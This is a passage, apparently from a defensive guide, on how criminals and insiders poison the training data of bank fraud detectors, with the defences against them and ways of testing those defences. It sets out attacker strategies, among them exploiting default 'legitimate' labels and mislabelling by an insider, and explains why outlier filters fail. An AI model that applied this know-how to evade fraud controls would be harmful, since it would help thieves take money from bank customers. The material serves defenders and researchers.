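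A useful *provenance record* for a training row lists who supplied each value, when the bank received it, who or what set the label, and every later change. The training table alone doesn't show whether a "legitimate" label came from an analyst or from a month without complaints, and these labels deserve different amounts of trust. But the record for an account thief's transfer would contain nothing odd, because the payment came from the customer's account and the bank's own rule set the label.

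Controls on people work better against an insider. The bank can stop the analysts who label cases from also approving the training data, and have a second analyst recheck a random sample of the cases they clear. If the bank rechecks a share *p* of cleared cases and the insider mislabels *n* of them, the chance that at least one comes up for a recheck is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The insider in the earlier example clears two frauds a day:

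| Working days | Wrong labels | Chance of a recheck if the bank samples 1% | Chance if it samples 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 30 | 60 | 45% | 95% |
| 60 | 120 | 70% | 99.8% |

One wrong label can pass for an honest mistake, so the bank should also compare analysts' error rates. With 5% sampling, about six of the 120 frauds would be sampled over the 60 days, and six errors should stand out. A computer should choose the sample after the analyst has closed the cases, or the insider will know which ones to handle honestly. The check fails if the second analyst is an accomplice, or if the fraud is too well disguised for anyone to recognise.

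Customers' confirmations in the bank's app also need a control, since a thief who has taken over an account can confirm payments too. The bank may still release a confirmed payment, but it shouldn't use the confirmation as a training label without other evidence.

A data vendor's digital signature shows that nobody changed the file after the vendor signed it, but it doesn't help if the intruder is inside the vendor's systems. A simple extra control is to store each device score as it arrived on the day of the payment, and to refuse any history that the vendor resends until someone has reviewed it. The intruder can then poison only the rows that arrive after the break-in.

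### Waiting for complaints

The account thief depends on the default label, so the bank can wait longer before applying it. In the earlier timetable, a seven-day wait lets frauds up to day 35 poison the day-42 model, the last one the group can exploit. With a 30-day wait, only frauds up to day 12 can poison it. At 60 accepted transfers a week, the longer wait cuts the number of useful poisoned rows from 300 to about 103.

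Complaints would reduce the number further. If the victims of 80% of those 103 frauds complain within 30 days, only about 21 rows enter the training data with the wrong label.

The drawback is that the model learns about changes in customers' habits 23 days later than before. The bank can still train on frauds as soon as they are confirmed, but this can skew the data. Suppose a popular shopping app launches and criminals start using it in the same week. For the next month, the training data would contain the frauds made through the app but none of the honest purchases, and the model might learn to treat use of the app as a sign of fraud. The bank could reduce this problem by phoning a random sample of the app's users and adding the payments they confirm as genuine to the training data.

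A bank can also apply the long wait only to payments to new recipients, because the criminal group has to send money to accounts it controls, and these are nearly always new to the victim. The bank could wait 30 days for transfers to any recipient the customer first paid within the last two months, and seven days for everything else. Most rent and utility payments would then reach the model quickly. The rule suits bank transfers better than card purchases, since honest cardholders often use unfamiliar shops.

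To choose the length of the wait, the bank can rebuild last year's models with waits of 7, 14, 30 and 60 days. For each wait, it should count the wrong labels that would have entered the training data and measure recall on fraud from the following two weeks. If scams change quickly, a short wait may catch more fraud overall despite the extra wrong labels.

### Removing suspicious examples

*Sanitisation* removes suspicious examples before training. *Robust fitting* limits the influence of examples that the model fits badly. Both usually rely on poisoned data looking different from clean data.

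NIST describes an early sanitisation method that tests each training example separately and excludes it if adding it makes the model less accurate. With two million payments, that would take at least two million tests. The method would probably also miss the account thief, because a single accepted transfer hardly changes the model's accuracy, even if 300 together do.

Other methods remove the examples with the highest loss, meaning those whose labels disagree most with the model's predictions. For logistic regression, a payment with fraud score *S* has a loss of −ln(1 − S) if its label is "legitimate" and −ln(S) if its label is "fraud". Four invented payments show what such a filter would remove:

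| Payment | Score | Recorded label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account thief's accepted transfer | 0.20 | Legitimate (wrong) | 0.22 |
| Unusual but honest payment that an investigator cleared | 0.90 | Legitimate | 2.30 |
| Fraud that the detector missed and the customer reported | 0.10 | Fraud | 2.30 |
| Obvious fraud that an insider cleared | 0.95 | Legitimate (wrong) | 3.00 |

The filter would keep the thief's transfer and remove the fraud that the customer reported, which is the most useful example for training the model. The example bank has only 6,000 known frauds, so deleting the 20,000 rows with the highest loss (1% of the data) could remove every fraud that the detector had missed. The filter does find the insider's wrong label. A bank should therefore use it to choose cases for a second analyst to check, without deleting any rows automatically.

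Paladini and colleagues tested two filters for detecting unusual records. One measures how far a record is from its nearest neighbours. The other uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary records and therefore reproduces unusual ones badly. The table shows how each filter changed the amount stolen, averaged over the attacker's three strategies.

| Detector | Nearest neighbours, black-box attacker | Nearest neighbours, gray-box | Autoencoder, black-box | Autoencoder, gray-box |
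|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | +25% | −5% | +46% | −32% |
| Active learning | +7% | −11% | +17% | −27% |
| XGBoost | +30% | +8% | −5% | +4% |
| Logistic regression | −3% | −11% | +13% | −15% |
| Neural network | +11% | +9% | −15% | −4% |
| Support vector machine | +11% | +26% | −19% | 0% |

Thefts rose in 12 of the 24 comparisons and fell slightly in the other 12, which is about what we would expect if the filters had no effect. Paladini and colleagues attribute the changes to which customers the attacker happened to choose. The filters fail because the attacker copies the victim's usual amounts and times, so the fraudulent transfers look like honest ones.

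#### Filters that make the model worse

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found a related weakness in models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. They tested three well-known defences:

- **TRIM** repeatedly selects the training points that the model fits best and trains only on those.
- **Huber** regression gives large errors less influence than ordinary regression does.
- **SEVER** removes points that pull the model's parameters unusually hard in one direction.

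In one study, the attacker gave a weight of α to causing damage and 1 − α to avoiding detection. When the attacker mainly wanted to avoid detection (α = 0.1), most of the defences left the model less accurate than no defence. Even when the attacker ignored detection, some defences helped only while poison made up less than about 15% of the data.

With enough poison, the fitted line moves so far towards the poisoned points that the genuine points have the larger errors, and a filter that removes points with large errors starts to delete genuine data. In one artificial example, TRIM, one such filter, rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. Most of these defences also need an estimate of how many points are poisoned, which a real defender doesn't have.

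Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean as an alternative. It fits a model that also estimates its own uncertainty, then removes points that fall outside a band around the prediction. The band widens as the data become more contaminated, so the defender doesn't have to guess the amount of poison. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data.

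An account thief who supplies 0.015% of a bank's data couldn't shift the model that far. The attacker in these experiments also knew all the training data and could set both features and labels. The results are more relevant to a lender that buys whole loan files from a broker. In a bank's fraud detector, the filter is more likely to leave the poison in place and discard useful data, as in the table of losses.

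#### When attackers exploit the labelling rule

In another recent experiment, on malware detectors, the attacker's position closely resembles the account thief's. Companies often train these detectors on labels from antivirus programs, many of which look for short, fixed patterns of bytes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, changed a few bytes in each file so that the antivirus programs gave it the wrong label, while the features the detector learns from stayed almost the same. The attacker never touches the training data; the labelling process itself assigns the wrong label, much as a bank's default rule does for an unnoticed fraud.

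The researchers chose 60 target files, half of them malware, and made 100 slightly different poisoned examples for each. They labelled a file harmless only if all 13 antivirus programs passed it. Eight kinds of detector trained on the results misclassified an average of 92% of the original targets, while their performance on ordinary files hardly changed. The average attack success rate was still 82% to 87% when the researchers tried six defences one at a time.

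Five of the six defences were filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of examples in each class. Poison made up about 3.7% of the training data, so a filter that ranked it correctly could have removed all of it. The paper's figure of 0.06% is the amount of poison for each target. Results varied a lot. Filtering by loss reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 55% on one detector that treats files as images, but the rate rose from 87% to 88% on another detector.

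Requiring agreement among 13 label sources gave little protection because the attacker could satisfy all of them. A bank should be equally careful about counting "no complaint", "no alert" and "no analyst's objection" as three separate reasons to trust a payment, because all three can follow from a single low score and an inattentive customer.

Yang and colleagues recommend provenance records, extra checks on borderline labels, and limits on how many near-identical examples can enter the training data. A bank could adapt the last idea by counting all of a customer's payments to each new recipient as at most one ordinary payment. The account thief's 300 transfers would then count as 30 if each victim's money went to one recipient. The group could regain some of the weight by using more recipients, but it would have to open or hire more accounts. The bank would also learn more slowly from honest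 payments to a new landlord or builder.

### Proofs that a prediction can't change

A *certified defence* is a training method with a proof that a given prediction can't change if the attacker poisons at most a stated number of examples. The proof holds even if the poisoned examples look exactly like data from honest customers.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) obtains the proof from a vote:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns an example's contents into a number, assigns each training example to one of *k* groups.
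2. The bank trains a separate model on each group.
3. All the models vote on each new payment, and the majority decides.

An added or removed example belongs to one group, so it can change only one model and one vote. If n₁ models vote for the winning class and n₂ for the other, the result can withstand about

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

such changes. Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a transfer is fraudulent. Each changed vote takes one from the 80 and adds one to the 20, so after 30 changes the vote is 50 to 50. The transfer stays blocked despite 29 poisoned examples, or 30 if the bank treats a tie as fraud. Editing an existing example may count as two changes, because the new version can fall into a different group.

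The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* explains that voting defences assume the attacker supplies only a small fraction of the training set. A bank can easily meet that condition, but the number of poisoned examples must also be small compared with the number of models voting.

The simulated attacks on the Italian bank's data added about 55 to 200 frauds to the training set. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models can withstand only 50 changes, so it couldn't guarantee any prediction against the smallest of those attacks. With the same 80 to 20 split, withstanding 200 poisoned examples would take about 670 models, and withstanding the account thief's 300 rows would take 1,000.

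Fraud is too rare to train that many models. If the example bank divides its two million payments among 1,000 models, each learns from 2,000 payments, of which about six are fraudulent. Few of the models would be good enough to agree on a difficult case. *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports a guarantee for at least half of its test images against more than 500 added or removed training images, but its data were handwritten digits, with plenty of examples of every class.

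Yang and colleagues included this method among their six defences but used only five models. A vote among five models can withstand at most two poisoned examples, and each target had 100, so the method's poor result doesn't contradict the proof.

#### What one payment can change

The certificate counts poisoned training rows, but an accepted transfer also changes the aggregated features of the customer's later payments. If the hash function assigns those payments to several groups, one transfer can affect several models, which the certificate doesn't cover.

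The bank could limit much of this effect by grouping payments by customer, so that all of a customer's payments go to the same model. Thirty compromised accounts could then change at most 30 votes, however many transfers they made. An 80 to 20 vote for fraud would fall at worst to a 50 to 50 tie, so the account thief would still fail if a tie counts as fraud.

This works only if every feature comes from the customer's own records. A feature such as the total that all customers sent to a recipient would let poisoned records in one group affect the others. Choosing or scaling features on the full dataset before dividing it would have the same effect.

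The guarantee also covers only a payment with fixed features. The thief's earlier transfers change the features of the next one, which may then be approved even though every model would still give the same answer for the original version. A certified answer can still be wrong. If 80 of 100 models trained on clean data would approve a fraudulent payment, the proof guarantees that approval as firmly as it would a correct answer.

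#### Later methods

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a defence in which the models share training data. To replace 100 models, the method might divide the data into 400 parts and copy each part into four of 400 training sets. Each model still learns from about 1% of the data, and one poisoned example can affect up to four of the 400 votes. The guarantee can be stronger because several poisoned examples may affect the same models and so change fewer votes in total.

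*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting, in which the models choose between the two most popular classes. This raised certified accuracy on image datasets by up to 3–4%, and by more when combined with another improvement. A second round can't help a fraud detector that chooses only between "fraud" and "legitimate", because it would repeat the first.

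Differential privacy limits how much any one training row can affect the model. NIST notes that this definition implies protection against poisoning, but that differential privacy may make the model less accurate. In its strictest form, with a privacy setting ε, an attacker who adds *m* rows can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(mε). If ε is 0.01, 30 rows can raise the probability of a chosen outcome by a factor of at most 1.35, which is tolerable, but 300 rows can raise it by a factor of up to 20. If ε is 1, a common choice for privacy, the limit is too loose to be useful even for 30 rows.

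A bank that wants to keep its existing model can instead try to measure how much poisoned data a particular prediction would withstand. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), whose example is a loan applicant who poisons the data to get approved, proves that finding the exact amount is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large dataset. The paper therefore calculates a lower and an upper bound. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers exact answers for unmodified training. Mixed-integer programs can become very slow as they grow, so this method looks more suitable for a lender with a small scorecard than for a bank with millions of payments.

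### Training on simulated frauds

Paladini and colleagues try to block the thief's transfers before they can poison anything. Their method works with any kind of detector and has four steps, which the bank repeats at every retraining:

1. **Train a preliminary model.** The bank uses its normal data and settings, plus any artificial frauds left over from earlier rounds.
2. **Make new artificial frauds.** It picks random honest transfers made since the last retraining and changes the details that a thief finds hard to imitate, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. The amount and time stay the same. The bank recomputes the aggregated features and keeps only the artificial frauds that the preliminary model accepts.
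3. **Put them in the training data.** Each one replaces the honest transfer it came from, with the label "fraud".
4. **Train the final model** on the result.

In one example, a customer's transfer of €3,100 to an Italian account becomes a transfer of the same amount, at the same time, to a Spanish account, from another network and without text-message confirmation. The model learns that a transfer can be fraudulent even when its amount and time are familiar.

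The method assumes that the training data were clean before the attack began and that the bank knows roughly how such attacks work. The bank doesn't need to know the attacker's exact rules or surrogate model.

#### Results

The table shows the average change in the amount stolen with retraining every two weeks. At the highest setting, artificial frauds made up half of the fraud examples.

| Detector | Share of artificial frauds | Black-box attacker | Gray-box | White-box |
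|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 30% | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| Active learning | 20% | −6% | −56% | −24% |
| XGBoost | 10% | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Logistic regression | 40% | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | 20% | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Support vector machine | 50% | −91% | −86% | −73% |

Most of these reductions are much larger than the random variation in the tests of the two filters. The greedy black-box attacker took €264,530 from the original XGBoost detector and nothing from the defended one. Attackers with full knowledge still took money from every defended detector, but 18% to 84% less, depending on the detector and strategy. They had an exact copy of the defended model, so in almost every run they could still find some transfers that it accepted.

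The active-learning detector is the exception. Its losses to the conservative black-box attacker were 32% higher with the defence (€61,491) than without it (€46,622). The paper's introduction gives this figure as a reduction, but the results table shows an increase. With weekly retraining, the largest increase was 39%. Changes of this size could be due to the choice of victims, so it is safest to conclude that the defence had no reliable benefit for this detector against black-box attackers.

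False positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A detector that already raised 200 false alarms a day would raise 27 to 165 more, which would cost roughly €8,000 to €50,000 over two months at €5 per review. In the greedy black-box attack on the random forest, the defence saved about €61,000. A bank would pay for the extra alarms every month but save that money only if it faced such an attack, although the defence should also stop some thieves who don't use poisoning.

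Paladini and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training on the neural network. This adds examples that an algorithm has altered slightly to increase the model's error as much as possible. Thefts rose by 13% with a black-box attacker and fell by 4% to 6% with better-informed ones. Because the algorithm directly changes aggregated features, which thieves can't do, the altered examples probably don't resemble real frauds.

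#### Why later frauds still get through

The defence is much better at stopping a victim's first fraud than later ones. For limited-knowledge attackers, the median detection time fell to between two and five days, so the bank froze most accounts before they could contribute many poisoned rows. But the thefts that continued sometimes grew faster than before. In the greedy black-box attack on the support vector machine, the average weekly increase rose from 105% to 204%, even though the total stolen fell by 91%.

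In the same attack, there were 13 victims per run for whom the bank never stopped a fraud without the defence, and between one and two with it. The thief's total takings divided by the number of these victims came to about €27,000 each without the defence and about €23,000 with it. This measure is rough, because some of the money came from other victims before the bank froze their accounts, but it suggests that the defence mainly reduced the number of accounts the thief could keep using.

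A first fraud usually goes to a recipient the victim has never paid, from a connection they have never used. The artificial frauds train the model to detect that combination. Once the bank accepts a fraudulent transfer, it trains on the transfer as legitimate. The recipient and perhaps the connection also become part of the victim's history, so the next fraud looks more familiar.

The method creates artificial follow-up frauds, but they imitate the thief's poorly. For each detail, such as the recipient or the IP address, it either reuses the value from the victim's last artificial fraud or picks a new one, with equal probability. It keeps the original payment's amount, so the artificial frauds don't grow from round to round as the thief's do. Paladini and colleagues admit that this approach is too general and suggest creating more follow-ups with higher amounts.

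#### Attacks the training doesn't cover

The researchers chose each detector's share of artificial frauds by testing it on transfers from their own white-box attacks, so the defence was partly tuned to the attackers it later faced. A thief who also chooses the recipient and the connection carefully, like the one Ventura simulated, would undermine the defence's main assumption.

Lending research points to the same weakness. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth et al., 2026) studies evasion rather than poisoning, but the training problem is similar. In its experiments, simulated loan applicants could change only details that real applicants control. Models trained on one kind of attack resisted it and closely related attacks well, but gained little protection against random changes to the application. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection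 without reducing accuracy on honest applications.

A bank should therefore vary its artificial frauds. Some could come from a new connection and others from the victim's own device, as they would if malware had infected it. Some should send a larger amount to an earlier recipient. The bank should also keep at least one type of attack out of training, to test whether the defence works on frauds the model wasn't trained on. Attacks designed to defeat the defence need a separate test.

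### A choice for each attacker

| Attacker | Start with | Then add | Don't rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account thief | A 30-day wait for transfers to new recipients | Training on varied simulated frauds | Outlier filters |
| Insider who labels cases | A second check on 5% of cleared cases | A second check on the cases with the highest loss | Simulated frauds |
| Compromised data vendor | Stored copies of the original device scores | A second detector that doesn't use the scores | A signature on the vendor's files |

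Against the account thief, the longer wait is the first defence to try because it is easy to test on past data and removes wrong labels, whether deliberate or accidental. It does not stop the theft itself. If the four-run comparison shows that poisoning adds almost nothing to the thief's takings, the bank can keep the shorter wait. It can still decide whether the simulated frauds protect against evasion well enough to justify the false alarms they cause.

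People need to check the insider's labels because the payments are real and unchanged. A random sample should come first, since the insider may clear frauds with only moderately high scores, which a check based on loss would miss. A bank with few analysts could sample 1% of all cleared cases and a higher percentage of those that benefit a recipient who appears repeatedly.

The vendor's low rating justifies starting with the cheaper control. A second detector costs more, since the bank has to maintain it and review payments that pass only because of the device score, though it could limit those reviews to large payments. Nothing the vendor sends can alter this detector directly, but frauds that a false score helps to pass can still enter its training data as "legitimate". The 30-day wait for new recipients would also catch some of these frauds.

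## Checking whether a defence works

A bank can test most of these defences on past data before paying for them. Lunghi and colleagues point out that researchers developed most attacks against static systems. Fraud detectors work on a stream of payments, so the bank can't simply copy a published test and needs one in which the detector keeps retraining during the attack. Each step below prevents a mistake that could distort the results, usually by making the defence look better than it is.

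| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Split the data by date | The detector trains on payments from after the test |
| 2. Simulate retraining and label delay | The detector learns from labels the bank didn't have yet |
| 3. Run the attack without the defence, and with controls | The defence gets credit for beating a weak attack, or for stopping evasion rather than poisoning |
| 4. Allow only changes the attacker could make | The results depend on payments that couldn't exist |
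| 5. Let the attacker adapt to the defence | The defence works only against attackers who don't know about it |
| 6. Repeat with other victims and random seeds | A lucky draw looks like a real effect |

### Keeping later information out

A bank with two years of payment data can train the detector on months 1 to 12, choose the alarm threshold and the defence's settings on months 13 to 15, and simulate the attack in months 16 to 24. If it split the data randomly instead, the detector might train on a scam's April payments and then be tested on the same scam's March payments. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, calls random cross-validation, which repeats such splits, invalid for time-ordered data.

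Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much random splitting inflated the ROC area on a public set of card payments. Guessing gives a ROC area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The inflation was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 payments, but only 0.013 on the full set of about 285,000, after allowing for the size of the training data.

The months reserved for tuning also matter, because choosing a threshold or model version on the test period gives the detector information it wouldn't have before deployment (*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, 2026). When Roth chose among models by their test results, the reported score rose by 0.04 on average.

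The tester also needs two sets of labels, one for training and one for scoring. The detector should train on the labels the bank would have had on each retraining date. If a customer reports a fraud on day 50, the model trained on day 42 must still treat that payment as legitimate, provided the waiting period had passed by then. For scoring, every simulated fraud should count as fraud, even if the bank never discovers it. In the artificial data used by *KONTOGRAPH*, only 14.5% of 2,995 criminal payments had a label, so a score based only on labelled crimes would have ignored more than 2,500 of them.

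### Controls for the defence

If an attack would have failed anyway, any defence tested against it will look perfect. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned data, therefore checks that each attack succeeds on an undefended model, then compares each defence with a matching undefended run. A bank should do the same, using the same victims, dates and honest payments in the defended and undefended runs.

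It also needs to know what the defence stops. The invented amounts below extend the earlier four-run comparison. In every run, the thief raises the amounts each round, and the accepted frauds enter the customers' histories.

| Detector | Stolen without the defence | Stolen with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: never retrains | €120,000 | €55,000 |
| Clean: retrains on everything except the accepted frauds | €105,000 | €45,000 |
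| Poisoned: retrains on the accepted frauds as "legitimate" | €130,000 | €50,000 |

The defence saves €80,000 in the poisoned runs, but it also saves €60,000 in the clean runs, which contain no poisoned data. Only the €20,000 difference comes from reducing the loss caused by poisoning, which falls from €25,000 to €5,000.

The clean run remains the main control, but the frozen run shows whether retraining helps during an attack. Here the undefended bank loses €10,000 more by retraining on poisoned data than by keeping its old model.

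Without these controls, nobody can tell how much of the savings that Paladini and colleagues report comes from preventing evasion and how much from preventing poisoning. Their defence may mostly prevent evasion, which would still be useful, but a bank shouldn't record it as protection against poisoning.

The bank should also run the defence without an attack, since it will usually operate that way. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most didn't discuss the effect on a clean model. They also recommend reporting how much computing time a defence adds, which papers rarely do.

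### Ruling out impossible changes

An attack that changes each number in a loan record separately can easily produce a monthly instalment that doesn't match the loan's amount, interest rate and term. The tester can delete such records afterwards or make the attack produce valid ones from the start.

In the *FraudBench* benchmark (August 2026), Zeng, Bi and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They tested evasion, not poisoning, and they split the data at random and trained each model only once. Their results are still relevant to the account thief, whose attack begins with evasion.

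The table shows how many valid records changed a neural network's prediction, averaged over three runs. "Repair" means correcting the record after each step of the attack, for example by recalculating the instalment. "Freeze" means repairing the record and also leaving unchanged any field the attacker couldn't alter, such as a credit bureau record.

| Dataset | Filter afterwards | Repair during the attack | Repair and freeze |
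|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loan defaults) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online card payments) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A lender that filtered afterwards would have thought itself almost immune. In fact, the original attack was just bad at producing valid loans.

Surprisingly, freezing fields produced more successful attacks on the loan data. The published percentages imply that about 2,830 answers changed with or without freezing, but without it about a quarter of those records broke some other rule. On the online payments data, freezing made the attack much weaker, presumably because the network relied on fields the attacker couldn't change.

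Filtering can also change which model looks safest. In a black-box attack on online payments, the neural network scored best of three models before filtering and worst afterwards, while XGBoost went from worst to best. A bank that chose its detector from the filtered scores could pick the wrong one.

The counts cover every changed answer, so they may include honest payments that the model newly flags, which don't help a thief. The limit on changes is also in scaled units rather than euros. A poisoning test in which the attacker submits only raw payments, as recommended earlier, avoids most of these problems.

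### An attacker who knows the defence

Only about 58% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on jointly trained models and found that about 40% used simplistic attacks and about 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is naturally hard to poison.

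Paladini and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Their white-box attacker is close to adaptive, but when a transaction is rejected it only lowers the amount, whereas the defence relies mainly on the recipient and the connection.

The bank's own adaptive attacker should target whatever the defence depends on:

| Defence | What to let the simulated attacker do |
|---|---|
| Longer wait for payments to new recipients | Use recipients that no longer count as new |
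| Training on simulated frauds | Send frauds that differ from the simulated ones |
| Second check on cases with the highest loss | Mislabel only frauds with moderate scores |
| A vote among models grouped by customer | Spread the same number of frauds over more accounts |

The adaptive attacker should have the same number of accounts and the same amount of time and money as the ordinary one, except when the test is about the number of accounts. If their resources differ, the tester can't tell whether the extra theft came from knowledge of the defence or from resources.

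The bank should also keep simple attacks in the test. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets, among the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks, still succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defence.

### Repeating the test

An average success rate can hide large differences between victims. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran each of 900 targeted attacks on an image classifier eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

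The easiest targets tended to be images that a clean model classified inconsistently during training. A bank can look for customers whose payments are classified differently across training runs and test them as a separate group. Adding them to the randomly chosen victims without reporting it would distort the average.

Suppose the bank tests a defence on ten separate sets of thirty victims. Compared with the undefended runs, thefts change by the following amounts, in thousands of euros:

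−62, −55, −48, −41, −37, −30, −22, −9, +4, +18

The average saving is €28,200, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly €10,000 to €47,000. The defence probably helps, although thefts rose in two of the ten sets. If the spread were the same but there were only three sets, as in the bank study, the interval would extend about €65,000 either side of the average, and the bank couldn't rule out that the defence does harm.

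Repeating a test with a new random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, does not replace testing on different victims. Runs that share victims and training data are not independent, so they can make a result look more certain than it is. Roth found that the usual 95% intervals from cross-validation, whose runs share training data, contained the true value only 55% of the time.

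The number of frauds in the test set also matters. For one card dataset, FraudBench used a test set of about 5,700 payments, of which only about ten were fraudulent. The network's main score was 0.683, with a standard deviation of 0.189 across random seeds, which is too noisy for comparing defences.

### Measuring performance when fraud is rare

If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a detector that approves every payment is 99% accurate. More useful measures are calculated from four counts: frauds caught (TP), frauds missed (FN), false alarms (FP) and legitimate payments approved (TN).

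- *Precision* = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real frauds.
- *Recall* = TP / (TP + FN), the share of frauds caught.
- *Cost-weighted accuracy* = 1 − (FP + k·FN) / (FP + TN + k·(TP + FN)), where a missed fraud costs as much as *k* false alarms.

Paladini and colleagues set *k* to the number of legitimate payments divided by the number of frauds. The last formula then gives the average of the percentage of frauds caught and the percentage of legitimate payments passed. The table applies the formula to 100,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, so *k* is 99.

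| Detector | False alarms | Frauds missed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 1,000 | 99% | None | 0% | 50% |
| Original | 4,950 | 100 | 95% | 15.4% | 90% | 92.5% |
| With a defence | 7,425 | 100 | 92% | 10.8% | 90% | 91.3% |

The original detector's cost is 4,950 + 99 × 100 = 14,850 out of a maximum of 198,000, so its score is 1 − 14,850/198,000 = 92.5%. The defence adds 2,475 false alarms but lowers this score by little more than one percentage point.

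The value of *k* doesn't reflect real costs either. If each review costs €5, 99 false alarms cost €495. A bank that loses €1,000 on an average missed fraud should use a *k* of 200, because 200 reviews cost €1,000.

All these figures depend on a single threshold. Lowering it usually raises recall and reduces precision, and plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the *precision-recall curve*. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect detector and about the fraud rate, here 0.01, for one that ranks payments at random.

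The precision-recall area can expose a problem that the ROC area understates. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) tested a random forest on later transactions than those used to tune it. The ROC area fell from 0.977 to 0.853, while average precision, a common estimate of the precision-recall area, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Part of the fall in average precision may be due to the lower fraud rate in the later period, so a bank should compare precision-recall areas only on the same test data.

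Roth found that changing the measure reversed the ranking of two models on 31 of 100 datasets. The bank should therefore choose its measures before seeing the results.

As the bank simulation showed, a model's ordinary performance is a poor guide to its security. When Khan and Abusaqer planted backdoors in models that recognise handwritten digits, the backdoors worked more than 98% of the time, but accuracy on clean images changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point. A test of a defence should therefore mainly measure how far the attacker achieves their objective, such as how much money they steal.

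### Turning false alarms into work

A 5% false-positive rate on the bank study's roughly 170,000 test payments would produce about 8,500 false alarms in two months. A defence that raised the rate from 5% to 7.5% would add about 4,250 more. At ten minutes each, these would take about 708 hours to review. An analyst who works seven hours a day for 42 working days has 294 hours, so the bank would need two or three more analysts.

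A defence may also stop more theft only because it raises more alarms. To check this, the bank can lower the original detector's threshold until it raises as many alarms as the defended one, then run the attack again. If the thief steals no more with the original detector in place than with the defended one, lowering the threshold stops at least as much theft as the defence does.

Paladini and colleagues compared their defended detectors with the originals without matching the number of alarms, so some of the reported savings could come from flagging more payments.

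### Counting the frauds nobody caught

Median detection time counts only the frauds that a detector catches, so missing the difficult ones can improve the figure. Against the bank study's conservative black-box attacker, the median detection time was 2.7 days for the support vector machine and 16.2 days for the random forest. But the support vector machine failed to stop a third of the attacks on individual victims, compared with 11% for the random forest, and lost more than four times as much money. In the white-box attacks, the median is undefined because the detectors caught nothing.

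*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, includes the cases where the event hasn't happened yet. Here the event is the bank freezing a compromised account. Suppose we run three detectors for 28 days, each against a thief with ten compromised accounts. With detector A, from the earlier example, the bank freezes six accounts, on days 3, 5, 8, 12, 16 and 23. With detector B it freezes two, on days 2 and 4, and with detector C it freezes none.

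| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median detection time, caught frauds only | 10 days | 3 days | No value |
| Time until half the accounts are frozen | 16 days | More than 28 days | More than 28 days |
| Accounts still open on day 28 | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Average days open, out of 28 | 17.9 | 23.0 | 28.0 |

The usual measure makes B look best, while the other three rank A first. The average days open can also be calculated even for a perfect attack, because an account the bank never freezes counts as open for all 28 days.

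Sometimes the thief loses an account before the bank detects anything, perhaps because the customer changes the password. The *Kaplan–Meier* method counts that account only for as long as the thief had it. At each freeze, it multiplies the share of accounts still open by

1 − (accounts frozen that day / accounts the thief still controls)

Suppose the thief loses two of detector A's four unfrozen accounts, on days 10 and 14. After the freeze on day 8, the share still open is 70%. The thief controls six accounts just before the freeze on day 12, so the share falls to 70% × 5/6 = 58%. Only four remain just before the freeze on day 16, so the share falls to 58% × 3/4 = 44%.

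The method assumes that the bank would have frozen the lost accounts at the same rate as the others. This assumption is wrong if the thief abandoned those accounts because the bank was about to freeze them.

### Six defences against two attacks

Fraud studies differ in their data, attackers and measures. Maniscalchi (2023) argued that their methods can't be compared directly without a common benchmark, and introduced one called FraudBench, which is separate from the 2026 work of the same name. A 2025 framework from the Politecnico di Milano compared six defences against two poisoning attacks on transaction data from an Italian bank.

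The best defence depended on the attack. Against an optimisation-based attack, a method called Rad-X reduced the money stolen by 96% with a black-box attacker and by almost 100% with a gray-box one, but by only 13% with a white-box one. Against a feature-based attack, the most effective defence, a set of hardening techniques applied to a neural network, reduced thefts by 28% on average and by up to 47% with a black-box attacker. With a white-box attacker, the largest reduction for this attack was 23%.

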